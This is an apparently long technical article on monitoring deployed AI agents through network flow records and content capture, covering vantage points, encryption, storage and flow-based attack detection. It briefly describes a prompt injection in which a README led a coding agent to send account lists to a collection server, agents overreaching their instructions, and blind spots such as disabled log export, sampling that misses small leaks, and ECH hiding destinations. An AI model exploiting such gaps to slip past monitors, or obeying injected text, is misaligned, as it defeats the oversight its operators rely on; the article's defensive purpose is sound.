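# Flow records versus full content capture for monitoring deployed AI agents

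## What it means to monitor an AI agent's network activity

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which answers its user in text, an agent runs commands, edits files, fetches web pages and calls other companies' services, often with nobody watching. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how companies can find agents that their IT departments never approved, uses a working definition of an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, a browser or the file system. Both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines fit this definition.

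Much of what an AI agent does crosses a network, so the people responsible for the agent can monitor it there, but they have to decide how much data to keep. A flow record summarizes one connection by listing the machines involved, the time, the duration and the number of bytes sent. Content capture also keeps what the machines sent each other. It lets overseers answer more questions, but it takes far more storage than flow records and exposes more about users, potentially everything they typed. The main question is how much oversight is possible with flow records alone.

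Network defenders were already choosing between metadata and full packet capture before AI agents existed. Bruneau (2019), in *Is Metadata Only Approach, Good Enough for Network Traffic Analysis?*, observed that encryption and the cost of storing terabytes of packets were pushing organisations towards metadata. He thought that rich metadata from hosts and networks could supply most of what an investigator needs, and that cases requiring packets were becoming rarer. Agents make that judgment harder to defend, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on the agent's instructions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, give the example of an agent writing a data analysis script, which looks the same as a compromised agent writing a malicious payload if the monitor records only system activity.

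### One task and the connections it opens

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the way an invoicing program reads dates. The agent sends the request and some source files to a model. The model proposes a date library, so the agent installs it from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and reads the library's documentation page. It then edits the code, runs the tests and pushes a commit (a saved set of changes) to GitHub. If the agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the connections look roughly like this:

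- `api.anthropic.com`, for the model, again and again as the loop turns
- `registry.npmjs.org`, for the package
- the documentation website
- `github.com`, for the push
- lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which turn each of these names into an address

*Network Filtering*, the manual for cc-deck, a tool that restricts which domains Claude Code can reach, lists the package and code hosts. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* adds separate hosts for sign-in and updates, optional telemetry, and a safety check on the domain of each web page before the agent fetches it.

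Real runs produce more flows than the list suggests. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs and counted 276,417 flows, or about 89 per run. The scenario closest to the invoice task averaged about 40, and tasks in which agents operated interactive applications averaged over 200. Not every action opens its own connection. Editing a local file opens none, and Claude Code sends web searches through the model provider, so a search appears only as more traffic to the model. Fetching a page, by contrast, adds a DNS lookup and a download.

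According to Anthropic, the body of each request to the model contains the full conversation so far, including the system prompt, every earlier turn and the tool results. After the agent downloads the documentation page from a website, it therefore sends the page to the model in its next request. Anyone who can read the connection to the model can see much of what the agent received over its other connections, which makes it both the most informative connection to capture and the most intrusive.

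### The same connection, recorded two ways

IPFIX and NetFlow are the two common formats for flow records. *RFC 7011* (Claise, 2013), the IPFIX specification, gives the standard definition of a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some interval and share certain properties. These properties are traditionally the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol, which together identify one direction of one connection. A flow record adds measurements, such as the total number of bytes, but includes none of the content that the two machines sent.

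Here is the outbound half of the agent's push to GitHub, with invented values. The layout is that of AWS's *Flow log record examples*, and the cloud provider IONOS uses the same fourteen fields:

`2 123456789010 eni-1235b8ca123456789 10.0.1.5 203.0.113.5 49761 443 6 31 18940 1796119200 1796119203 ACCEPT OK`

After the format version, the account and the network interface come the two addresses, the two ports, the protocol (6 means TCP), the packets, the bytes, the start and end in seconds since 1970, the firewall's decision and a logging status. Set beside the readable version of the same connection, the record looks like this:

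| | Flow record | Readable content |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 10.0.1.5, port 49761 | Git, with the developer's credentials |
| Destination | 203.0.113.5, port 443 | `github.com`, repository `example-org/invoices` |
| Time | 10:00:00 to 10:00:03 UTC, 1 December 2026 | the same |
| Volume | 31 packets, 18,940 bytes | one commit, two changed files |
| Material sent | absent | the new code and the message "Accept ISO dates" |

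The payload is the data a packet carries, as opposed to its addressing headers. Full packet capture stores both, but TLS, the protocol that protects most web and API traffic, makes the payload unreadable to anyone without the keys. Content means readable prompts, model outputs, tool-call arguments and decrypted payloads, so a company without the keys can store every payload its agents send and still have no content. Enriched metadata is a flow record with added fields, such as the domain name, a fingerprint of the software that opened the TLS connection, or the identity of the process or agent. Adding `github.com` to the record above would help an analyst a good deal, but it would not identify the repository.

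Even the readable column doesn't show why the agent pushed. The reason is in the developer's request and the model's reply, which travelled over a different connection.

### Five vantage points

What an overseer can record depends on where the recording happens, and different parties control the different places.

The first is the agent's own software. Claude Code can be configured to export a log event for each prompt and each completed tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt event by default includes the prompt's length but not its text, and a tool event includes the duration, whether the call succeeded, and the size in bytes of the input and the result. Prompt text, arguments and outputs must each be turned on separately. The default log is in effect a flow record made one layer higher up, with the advantage that it usually names the user. Administrators can fix these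 settings centrally. Otherwise, a developer can turn the export off, as can a settings file inside the repository the agent is working on. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a single shell command can escape this kind of instrumentation, since whatever the command launches runs outside the agent's code.

Monitoring on the host, the machine where the agent runs, closes much of that gap. AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the operating system's kernel. It copies text as the agent passes it to the encryption library, before encryption, and records the processes, files and connections that follow. It then links the text to these events by process ancestry, by timing, and by matching file names or web addresses in the model's response against later system calls. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, though the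 team ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without. *AgentLoupe* (2026) attaches one identifier to both the captured text and the resulting system events, so nobody has to infer the link afterwards. Whoever administers the machine controls this kind of monitoring, and on a company laptop that is usually the employer.

A firewall or gateway typically makes the flow records at the network exit, where egress (traffic bound for outside systems) leaves the agent's environment. The port number in these records helps little. Anthropic says that connections from Claude Science, another of its agent products, are almost entirely HTTPS on port 443. Joos and Pradel (2026) note in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and leaking data to an attacker's server both appear as a connection to some address on that port. Their remedy is a proxy that opens the TLS connection and reads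 the domain, method, full URL and body of each request. Many companies already run such proxies, and Anthropic states that Claude Code works with them once the company's root certificate is on the machine.

Monitoring at the network exit has blind spots that a proxy cannot fix. Canale and Soulis list three: the network team cannot tell which process opened a connection, does not see laptops outside the corporate network, and misses models that run locally. Address translation can also hide which machine opened the connection. In AWS's examples, records from beyond the gateway show the gateway's address instead of the agent's. When an agent runs in its vendor's cloud, as Claude Code on the web does, its connections start there and never pass through the customer's exit.

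The model provider receives every request in readable form and controls what happens to it, but it sees the agent's actions only second-hand. If the date library contained code that copied files to a stranger's server while printing "installed", the provider would see the word "installed" but not the copying. An agent can also reach its model through a cloud reseller, an aggregator or a relay with an arbitrary domain name, in which case that intermediary receives the readable requests first.

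The last place to monitor the traffic is the destination server, which can read what the agent sent because TLS protects data only in transit. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) gave several AI tools the same prompt to fetch a documentation site and logged what reached the server: the HTTP method and version, the URL, all the headers, the software's self-description and the client's address. GitHub would likewise hold the developer's full commit. But each destination receives only its own part of the task, and it belongs to a third party, so the overseer must ask for its logs.

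### Four jobs that monitoring serves

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures, which correspond fairly well to three purposes: attributing an action to a user or agent, raising an alert while misuse is under way, and reconstructing an incident afterwards. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* names a fourth purpose, proving compliance, alongside misuse detection. A record has to meet different requirements for each purpose.

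An alert has to arrive in time and must not go off constantly, which can take only a little information. If a company allows its agents to upload only to an internal code server, the flow record of a push to GitHub is enough to raise an alarm. If the company also allows uploads to GitHub, the same record is useless for alerting, because the company's repository and an attacker's may share an address.

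Reconstructing an incident requires much more data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says activity logs should contain all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including the prompts, the web pages it received, the model's reasoning traces and its planned actions. The paper acknowledges that such logs may contain personal information, and suggests putting redacted versions in incident reports and making fuller logs available to investigators. With flow records alone, an investigator would know when the push happened and how large it was, and could perhaps rule out a large theft of data, but could not tell which files were sent.

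Attribution means identifying both who started the agent and what caused it to act as it did, and a source address is not enough to establish either. Identifying who started it depends on identity fields, which can be inadequate even in detailed logs. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code runs on a bare API key, its events carry an installation number and a session number but no account. The cause of the agent's actions is harder to identify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with incident reporting for agents, notes that the cause may be whoever initiated the process, the input data of an agent to which work was delegated, a malicious delegate or tool, faulty communication between agents, or the deployment.

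Flow records may work best for compliance. To show an auditor that agents contacted only approved destinations last quarter, a company needs complete records much more than detailed ones. Sometimes a company also needs to prove that it did not keep content. For instance, Claude Code can emit an event when it deletes old session data, but if nobody starts the program on a machine, it won't delete the data or emit the event there.

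How much oversight is possible without content depends on the job. A company that has established how well it can check compliance without content still knows little about whether it could reconstruct an incident.

### Three kinds of misuse

The answer also depends on who is at fault. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that operates a web browser, sorts risks by which party is "misaligned": a user who asks for a harmful task, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or an adversarial website. If we broaden the website to any outsider and the mistake to any overreach, there are three cases: a user misuses an agent, an outsider hijacks it, or the agent exceeds its instructions.

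Hijacking usually works by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a project's README file directed a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to a collection server. An agent can also overreach without an attacker. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical prompts, it found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, including an email to the wrong recipient. Several of the agent incidents of 2026 were far more serious.

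Suppose instead that the developer's push goes to a stranger's public repository. The developer may have ordered it, the documentation page may have contained a planted instruction, or the agent may have picked the wrong repository unprompted. The flow record is identical in all three cases. The evidence that distinguishes them is, respectively, in the prompt, in the text of the web page, or in the mismatch between what the developer asked for and what the agent did. The choice of vantage point also depends on the case. A developer whose agent was hijacked has good reason to hand over its logs, but one who is stealing code may have switched them off. If that developer also administers the machine, the network exit is the nearest vantage point the employer still controls.

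## How flow records and packet captures are made, and what encryption hides

A router or firewall at the network exit makes flow records as it forwards packets. It keeps a table in memory, called a flow cache, with one entry for each flow in progress. *Flow Monitoring Explained*, a 2014 tutorial by Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, describes the procedure. For each packet, the device reads the two addresses, two ports and protocol, together called the five-tuple, and looks for a matching entry. If there is a match, it adds one to that entry's packet count, adds the packet's length to the byte count and updates the end time. Otherwise, it starts a new entry.

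A five-tuple covers only one direction of a connection, so GitHub's replies to the push in the previous section would have their own record unless the device uses an IPFIX option that merges the two directions.

The device turns a cache entry into a record when it considers the flow finished, or when it has waited long enough. Claise (2004), in *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9*, lists four triggers:

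- The device detects the end of the connection, for example from a closing flag (FIN or RST) in a TCP packet.
- No packet has arrived for a set time, the idle timeout.
- The flow has lasted longer than a set time, the active timeout.
- The device runs short of memory, or a counter is about to overflow.

Hofstede and colleagues give typical values of 15 seconds to 5 minutes for the idle timeout and 2 to 30 minutes for the active timeout. After an active timeout, the entry stays in the cache with its counters reset, so a long connection produces a series of records.

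AI agents can easily trigger both timeouts. If a coding agent keeps one connection to its model busy for 20 minutes and the active timeout is 2 minutes, the device will produce about ten records in each direction. If the agent then runs tests for a minute without sending anything, a 15-second idle timeout ends the flow, and the next request starts a new one. An analyst who treats each record as a connection will therefore overcount connections. The active timeout also delays alerts. If it is set to 30 minutes, a long upload may run for half an hour before any record of it exists.

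The device then acts as an exporter, sending the records to a server called a collector, which stores them. NetFlow v9 and IPFIX exporters also send templates, which list the fields in each record and their lengths. Most exporters use UDP, which does not resend lost messages, and a collector that misses a template may be unable to interpret any records until the exporter repeats it. Lost messages are a problem for compliance, which depends on complete records. Both protocols number their messages in sequence so that the collector can notice a gap. IPFIX sequence numbers count records, so the collector can work out how many are missing, which it can't do with NetFlow v9 because those numbers count messages.

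NetFlow v9 has no encryption or authentication. Claise warns that an attacker could read or alter the records in transit, or inject forged ones, perhaps to hide an attack. The designers assumed that the exporter and collector would share a private network. A company that monitors agents with flow records should keep the agents off that network or use IPFIX over TLS.

### What a record keeps and discards

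Nine fields make up the usual minimum. At the default lengths in NetFlow v9, they take 29 bytes:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Source and destination IPv4 addresses | 4 + 4 |
| Source and destination ports | 2 + 2 |
| Protocol | 1 |
| Packet count | 4 |
| Byte count | 4 |
| Times of the first and last packets | 4 + 4 |

An exporter can add other fields, including the TCP flags, the router interfaces, the machines' hardware addresses and the number of the network that owns each IP address. It discards the payload and the size, order and spacing of the packets, so one upload of 18,940 bytes and a slow exchange of small messages can have the same totals. It also combines the TCP flags from the whole flow into a single value.

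These are conventions, and IPFIX allows much more. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow by properties that can include fields from application headers. Hofstede and colleagues note that the official list of IPFIX fields includes one for a section of a packet's payload. Many configurations export only network and transport information, but the standard does not impose that limit, as Plixer's *Encrypted packet metadata vs. flow/IPFIX metadata*, a white paper from a company that sells flow-monitoring tools, says it does. A company that promises to keep "only IPFIX" could therefore still keep content, and its users would need to see the template to know which fields are exported.

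### Sampling and the connections it loses

On fast links, a device may be unable to process every packet, so the operator configures it to examine only one in N. If the device picks packets at random, a flow of *n* packets leaves a record with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n. The table applies this formula to the outbound half of four connections. The packet counts are illustrative, except for the push's 31 packets, which come from the earlier example.

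| Connection | Packets | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Short HTTPS request | 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| Push to GitHub | 31 | 96% | 27% | 3% |
| Upload of 1 GB | about 700,000 | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |

An agent could leak a password or an API key in one short request, which sampling can miss. Sampled records are therefore good evidence about bulk theft but poor evidence about small leaks. They also cannot prove that an agent never contacted a destination, which an auditor may want to know.

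Sampling packets shrinks flow data by less than the sampling rate suggests. Hofstede and colleagues tested it on one day's traffic (2.1 TB) between the University of Twente and the Dutch research network. Sampling one packet in ten cut the exported NetFlow v9 data from 2.5 GB to 1.1 GB, and sampling one in a thousand cut it about fiftyfold, to 49.5 MB. Long flows are still recorded under sampling, and the gaps between sampled packets can trigger the idle timeout and split one flow into several records. The main benefit of sampling is a lighter load on the router.

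A company that runs its agents in the cloud may get sampled flow records without asking for them. Google's flow logs capture about one packet in ten, or fewer on a busy machine, according to *Network security threat detection* (Lebovitz, 2021), a comparison of Google Cloud's monitoring products. Google estimates the missing packets from the captured ones, but it cannot do this for a connection if it captured none of that connection's packets.

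### Records with more detail

Between the plain flow record and full packet capture are several kinds of enriched metadata. For the GitHub push, they would add the following:

| Record | Added detail | Resulting description of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flow record | none | 10.0.1.5 sent 18,940 bytes to 203.0.113.5 |
| Cloud flow log | virtual machine, region or cloud account | The sender was the developer's cloud machine |
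| Zeek connection log | both directions, recognized protocol, how the connection ended | A TLS connection opened and closed normally |
| Zeek log with DNS and TLS fields | domain name, client fingerprint | The destination was `github.com`, and the client looked like Git |

A cloud provider can add the name of the virtual machine to its log because it runs the machine. Google's log gives more detail about each connection than a router's record does, but sampling can cause it to miss connections that a router without sampling would record.

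Zeek is an open-source program that reads packets and writes structured logs about them. Its connection log resembles a two-way flow record, with a code for how the connection ended and a guess at the protocol based on the payload instead of the port number. Each connection has an identifier that also appears in Zeek's DNS and TLS logs, so an analyst can go from a byte count to a domain name. Zeek needs a copy of every packet to do this. In the Google setup that Lebovitz describes, a mirroring service copies the traffic to Zeek, which passes on only metadata. This setup requires trusting whoever runs the mirror, even if nobody stores the packets.

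TLS fingerprints come from the ClientHello, the message a program sends to open a TLS connection. It lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional features (called extensions) that the program supports, and different programs send different lists. JA3, an older method, hashes these lists in the order they appear. When browsers began shuffling their extensions, JA3 gave the same browser a new fingerprint for each connection. JA4 sorts the lists before hashing them. It also adds a readable prefix that gives the TLS version, the number of encryption methods and extensions, and whether the client named a server.

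A fingerprint identifies a TLS library and its settings, but not the specific program using them. It could help an analyst tell a Git push from an upload by a Python script, even if both went to the same address, but two agents built on the same runtime will often share a fingerprint.

### Why captured packets are mostly unreadable

Full packet capture used to give investigators the content of traffic, but most of what it stores now is ciphertext. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, reports that HTTPS made up about 95% of all web traffic and 89% of automated traffic in September 2026. The automated figure includes crawlers and other simple bots, so it is only a rough guide to AI agents. An agent's calls to a commercial model will almost always use TLS.

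Plixer argues that encryption makes packet captures and flow records nearly equal in usefulness, since the extra header fields in a packet have little security value. Plixer has a commercial interest in this conclusion and overstates it. A packet capture also preserves the ClientHello and the exact size and time of every packet, which are used for traffic fingerprinting. But Plixer is right that the main loss is the content, since the capture of the GitHub push would contain the new code only in encrypted form.

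To decrypt recorded TLS 1.3 traffic after an incident, a company needs the temporary keys that the two sides created for that connection. The server's long-term private key can't decrypt the recording, so one of the machines involved has to save the temporary keys while the connection is running. If the agent's host can be set up to do that, it can usually be set up to log the unencrypted text directly, which is simpler.

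Readable content must therefore come from the agent's software or host, from the model provider or another destination, or from a decrypting proxy at the network exit.

### What a decrypting proxy does, and its risks

The company first creates its own root certificate and installs it on every machine it wants to inspect. When the agent connects to `github.com`, the proxy creates a certificate for that name, signs it with the company's key, and answers in GitHub's place. The agent accepts the certificate because its machine trusts the company's root. The proxy then opens a second TLS connection to the real GitHub. It decrypts data from each connection, inspects or records it, and encrypts it again for the other.

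In the example, the company would now have the repository name that the flow record lacked. The proxy also creates several new risks:

- The signing key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the root certificate, so a thief who obtained it could read or change the agents' traffic.
- The agent can no longer check GitHub's real certificate. If the proxy accepts a forged one, the agent has no way to find out.
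- The proxy handles API keys, Git credentials and prompts from the whole fleet in readable form, and one break-in could expose them all.
- The outer connection has only the TLS features that the proxy supports, which may be older than the agent's own.

According to Plixer, decryption also requires dedicated systems, key management and decisions about which traffic the company may lawfully or reasonably open. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and stop working behind a proxy, so administrators exempt their destinations from decryption. The company then has only metadata for those destinations.

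Host monitoring of the kind Zheng and colleagues built needs no signing key and doesn't change the agent's certificate checks, although it also collects sensitive text in one place. It seems the safer way to capture content from agents on machines that the company controls. A proxy makes more sense when the company distrusts whoever administers the machine, since that person could turn off host monitoring. They could also remove the root certificate, but connections through the proxy would then fail, and somebody would probably notice.

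### Encrypted Client Hello, encrypted DNS and QUIC

A company that does not decrypt traffic depends on what TLS leaves readable, which has been shrinking. The most useful readable part is the server name. Thousands of websites may share an IP address, so the client names the site it is connecting to in its ClientHello message. Until recently, the client always sent that name in plain text.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues specify that the hosting provider publishes an encryption key, normally through DNS. The client writes two ClientHello messages. It uses the provider's key to encrypt the inner message, which contains the real server name. The outer message carries the encrypted one and shows only a general name for the provider. An observer can tell which provider the client contacted, but not which of its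 customers' sites.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) became a formal standard in March 2026, though Cloudflare had already been using it for some time (Ullrich, 2026, *Encrypted Client Hello*). Server support has come almost entirely from Cloudflare. Of 640,694 popular servers with TLS 1.3 in February 2025, about 43% could complete an ECH connection, and all but six of those belonged to Cloudflare, according to a summary by Lantern, a maker of censorship circumvention software, of measurements from *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention* (2025). The number of sites advertising ECH keys fell from about 180,000 in November 2024 to 150,000 in April 2025. A scan of over 13 million domains in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil et al., 2026) still found extreme centralization. *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) adds that ECH requires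 more than upgrading clients and servers, which is enough for most changes to TLS.

ECH therefore hides some of an agent's destinations better than others. It would matter little for a destination with its own addresses, because the address identifies it. The documentation page in the invoice example is more likely to share an address with other sites behind a large provider. In Corrata's *Living with ECH* (2025), a vendor report, every outer message the researchers observed contained the same name, `cloudflare-ech.com`. If the documentation page contained a planted instruction, an investigator with only network records might not learn which site the agent had read.

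ECH does little good if the client has just looked up the same name in an unencrypted DNS query. Encrypted DNS hides these lookups by sending them over HTTPS, TLS or QUIC. A company monitoring its network exit then gets a flow record of the connection to the DNS resolver, but not the names the client looked up. If the company runs the resolver itself, it can still see every name, because the encryption protects queries only until they reach the resolver.

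QUIC, the transport protocol used by the newest version of HTTP, replaces TCP and encrypts most of what TCP left readable. An exporter can't see the TCP flags that mark the end of a connection, or any others, so it has to wait for the idle timeout to close the record. This is a small loss, since Hofstede and colleagues found that using the closing flags barely changed the number of records. A QUIC connection can also continue after the client changes its address, and it then appears as two unrelated flows. QUIC alone does not hide the server name, because an observer can derive the keys that protect its opening packets.

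| Technology | Hidden at the network exit | Still visible | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECH | server name, list of application protocols | server address, provider's general name, part of the client fingerprint | disable it on managed machines, or decrypt |
| Encrypted DNS | names in lookups | resolver's address, later connections | require its own resolver |
| QUIC | TCP flags, retransmissions | addresses, ports, packet and byte counts | block it, so that most software returns to TCP |

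None of these technologies removes any of the nine basic fields from a flow record. They mainly affect enriched metadata, and a company can undo much of the effect on machines it manages. Rescorla and colleagues suggest that managed enterprises could disable ECH by policy or intercept traffic. Disabling ECH is far less intrusive because it restores the domain names without exposing everything else users send, as a decrypting proxy would.

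### How much storage each record takes

A link that carries a steady 1 Gbit/s moves 10.8 TB of packets a day. If it carries 1,000 flows per second and each flow record takes 100 bytes, the records total 8.64 GB a day, or 1/1,250 of the packet volume.

A company with 1,000 agents that each open 2,000 connections a day would open 2 million connections a day, or about 23 per second. Li and colleagues measured an average of 89 flows per agent run, so each agent would complete about 22 runs a day. The packet estimate below assumes 125 KB per flow, the figure implied by the first example.

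| | 1 Gbit/s link | Fleet of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Packets, per day | 10.8 TB | 250 GB |
| Flow records, per day | 8.64 GB | 200 MB |
| Flow records, per year | 3.2 TB | 73 GB |

The Twente measurements can be used to check these figures. NetFlow and IPFIX exports were roughly 0.1% of the original traffic, and the compressed files on disk were 2,100 to 2,560 times smaller than the traffic. The campus produced about 50 million records that day, so each record took about 20 bytes after compression and represented about 42 KB of traffic. The estimate above therefore assumed too many bytes per record (100) and too few flows on the link. These errors partly cancel, and applying the Twente ratio of 2,100 to the 1 Gbit/s link gives about 5 GB a day instead of 8.64 GB.

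Cisco similarly says in an undated post that the space for hours of packets could hold two to three months of NetFlow records. At the Twente ratios for export and storage, one hour of packets takes as much space as six weeks to three months of records.

Separate records for each direction would double the fleet estimate for flow records to 400 MB a day, and timeouts would add more. Adding domain names and fingerprints might increase each record to 500 bytes, bringing 2 million records to 1 GB. Packet storage is harder to predict because it depends on the number of bytes transferred, not the number of connections. If each agent downloaded 5 GB of software a day, the daily packet capture would grow by 5 TB, while the flow records would hardly change.

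Even so, these amounts are small for a company that can afford 1,000 agents. Bruneau's point about the cost of storing terabytes of packets applies to whole corporate networks and is much weaker for an agent fleet that produces 250 GB a day. Searching the packets may be harder than storing them. Cisco warns that searching a week of packets from a busy network for everything one machine did may never finish, and recommends using flow records to narrow the search first.

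A log of the readable text can take less space than a capture of the encrypted packets. Claude Code sends the whole conversation again with each request to the model, as the previous section explained. Suppose a conversation grows evenly to 400 KB over 40 requests. The agent sends about 8.2 MB in total, and a packet capture has to store all of it, because the repeated text looks different each time it is encrypted. A log can store each part of the text once, in 400 KB. For the fleet's 22,000 runs a day, the log would take about 9 GB and the capture about 180 GB.

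## Detecting attacks from flow records alone

The 1,000 agents in the last section's estimate produce about 2 million flow records a day, far more than anyone could read, so the company needs rules or statistics to pick out the few worth investigating. Security researchers developed most of these methods to catch human intruders and malware, and some carry over to AI agents better than others.

### Known-bad and unapproved destinations

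The simplest rule compares each destination address with a blocklist of addresses that attackers have used before, and raises an alert when one matches. Lebovitz lists contact with known malicious addresses among the problems that Google's flow logs can reveal in real time. A blocklist fails when the attacker uses a new address or rents one from a cloud provider that also hosts legitimate services.

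An allowlist contains approved destinations, and a connection to anywhere else raises an alert. Lebovitz describes how a company can build one from flow records. The company first maps which machines normally connect to which destinations and drafts a policy from that map. It then checks which past traffic the policy would have blocked, corrects the policy and starts enforcing it.

Allowlists suit agents with narrow jobs. A company could approve most of the invoice agent's destinations in advance. The documentation website is harder to approve in advance, because an agent that may read any web page needs a list so long that it barely restricts anything. As the GitHub example showed, an allowlist also can't catch misuse of an approved destination.

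### Port and address scanning

An intruder who controls one machine often wants to find others to attack, and can scan for them by trying many addresses or ports to see which ones answer. In flow records, a scan appears as short connections from one source to many destinations (high fan-out), most of which fail.

Early scan detectors counted the addresses each source contacted. In 2004, the intrusion detector Snort by default flagged any source that contacted 5 addresses within 60 seconds. Two research laboratories had set Bro, now called Zeek, to flag a source at 20 addresses, and for common services it counted only failed attempts. A threshold low enough to catch slow scanners also flags busy but harmless machines.

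Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, replaced the count with a running score, a method they named threshold random walk. They had noticed that legitimate visitors to the two laboratories nearly always connected successfully, whereas scanners were guessing and usually failed. They assumed that a legitimate source succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner 20% of the time. Each source starts with a score of 1. Whenever it tries a new address, the detector multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome for a scanner, divided by its probability for a legitimate source:

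- After a failure, the score is multiplied by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
- After a success, the score is multiplied by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

The operator chooses a target detection rate β and a target false-alarm rate α. The detector labels the source a scanner if the score reaches β/α, and harmless if it falls to (1 − β)/(1 − α). With β = 0.99 and α = 0.01, these limits are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row give a score of 64, which isn't enough, but a fourth gives 256 and raises the alarm.

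The team replayed a day of traffic from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory through all three detectors:

| Detector | Scanners caught | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

The 96% detection rate is probably overstated. Jung and colleagues had no independent list of scanners, so they treated a source as a suspect if at least 80% of the addresses it tried did not respond. The detector measures the same property, and they admitted that their argument was "nearly circular".

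The false alarms are more informative for anyone monitoring agents. The fullest version of the Berkeley test produced 33, of which 29 were web crawlers and proxies. An AI agent researching a question behaves much like a crawler. It will trigger some false alarms when it follows links to dead servers or tries a service that has moved, but not when it requests a page that doesn't exist, because that request still reaches a working server and counts as a success.

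The method also requires knowing whether each connection succeeded. If each record covers only one direction, the collector has to find the record of the reply, which sampling may have dropped.

Threshold random walk was designed to detect outsiders probing a network, but a company with agents also wants to know whether its own machines are scanning. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) applied the same kind of test to local machines infected with worms, and combined it with limits on how fast a machine may open new connections. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) used the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations. That rate can expose a worm whose connections mostly succeed, but an agent that opens fifty search results in a minute has a high rate too.

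Detection is also harder on networks where machines and services come and go, a problem Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) address in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. A company that starts and stops agent containers all day has such a network, and a failed connection on it may only mean that a container has shut down.

### Regular check-ins with a controlling server

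Malware on an infected machine usually contacts a command-and-control server to collect instructions, often on a timer. Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012), in *DISCLOSURE*, built a system that looks for these servers in NetFlow records. It uses three groups of features:

- **Flow sizes.** Commands are short and vary little, so the system measures the average size, the spread, the number of distinct sizes and whether a pattern of sizes repeats.
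- **Client behaviour.** The system measures the intervals between each client's connections and checks whether different clients keep similar intervals. It also counts unanswered connections, since infected machines keep calling a server that has gone offline.
- **Daily rhythm.** Visits to an ordinary website rise during the day and fall at night, while check-ins continue around the clock.

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies each server. The team trained it on known command-and-control servers and popular websites. They tested it on a European university network with 1.2 billion flows a day and no sampling, and on a large internet provider's network that recorded one flow in 10,000. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the system detected 64.3% of the known malicious servers in the university network and 66.9% in the provider's. When the system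 was set to produce no false positives, it often detected only one server in three.

The system probably did worse on unlabelled traffic than these figures suggest. The university network had 53,426 servers with enough traffic to score, and at the 1% setting the system flagged 12,383 of them, or 23%. If the false-positive rate had really been 1%, there would have been about 530 false alarms. It is unlikely that nearly a quarter of the servers were controlling malware, so the false-positive rate was probably far higher on ordinary servers than on the popular websites used for testing.

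Bilge and colleagues then discarded alerts about servers in networks with a good reputation, which left 1,779. With this filter and the strictest setting, the system reported 111 previously unknown servers across both networks. Web searches turned up evidence of malware for 36 of them, and at least ten others looked like legitimate services.

*Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) covers a harder case, detecting the check-ins of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that criminals also use. These check-ins can imitate other kinds of traffic. Detection was much more reliable with NetFlow v9 fields than with those of the older NetFlow v5. The smallest and largest payload sizes sent by the infected machine were especially useful, because the imitation profile fixes them in advance. Detection was worse when the check-ins imitated web browsing over HTTPS, since ordinary web traffic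 is varied enough to include similar flows.

Agents can also connect at regular intervals for legitimate reasons. A coding agent may poll a build server every 30 seconds to check whether its tests have finished, and a company may schedule another agent to run every hour. Regular connections are therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the destination is unfamiliar.

### Large uploads and password guessing

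To catch bulk data theft, a detector can learn how many bytes each machine normally sends in a day and raise an alert when the total is, say, three standard deviations above average. It can also look for machines that send much more than they receive. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes byte counts and the ratio of bytes in the two directions as easy to compute and surprisingly effective for classifying traffic in general.

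These totals are misleading when the machine runs an agent. A coding agent uploads a lot of data to its model because it resends the whole conversation with every request. If the detector adds all destinations together, a busy day of legitimate work can look like data theft. The company should set a separate limit for the model provider, so that a 1 GB upload to anywhere else would stand out. The detector would still miss a stolen password, because it fits in a single packet.

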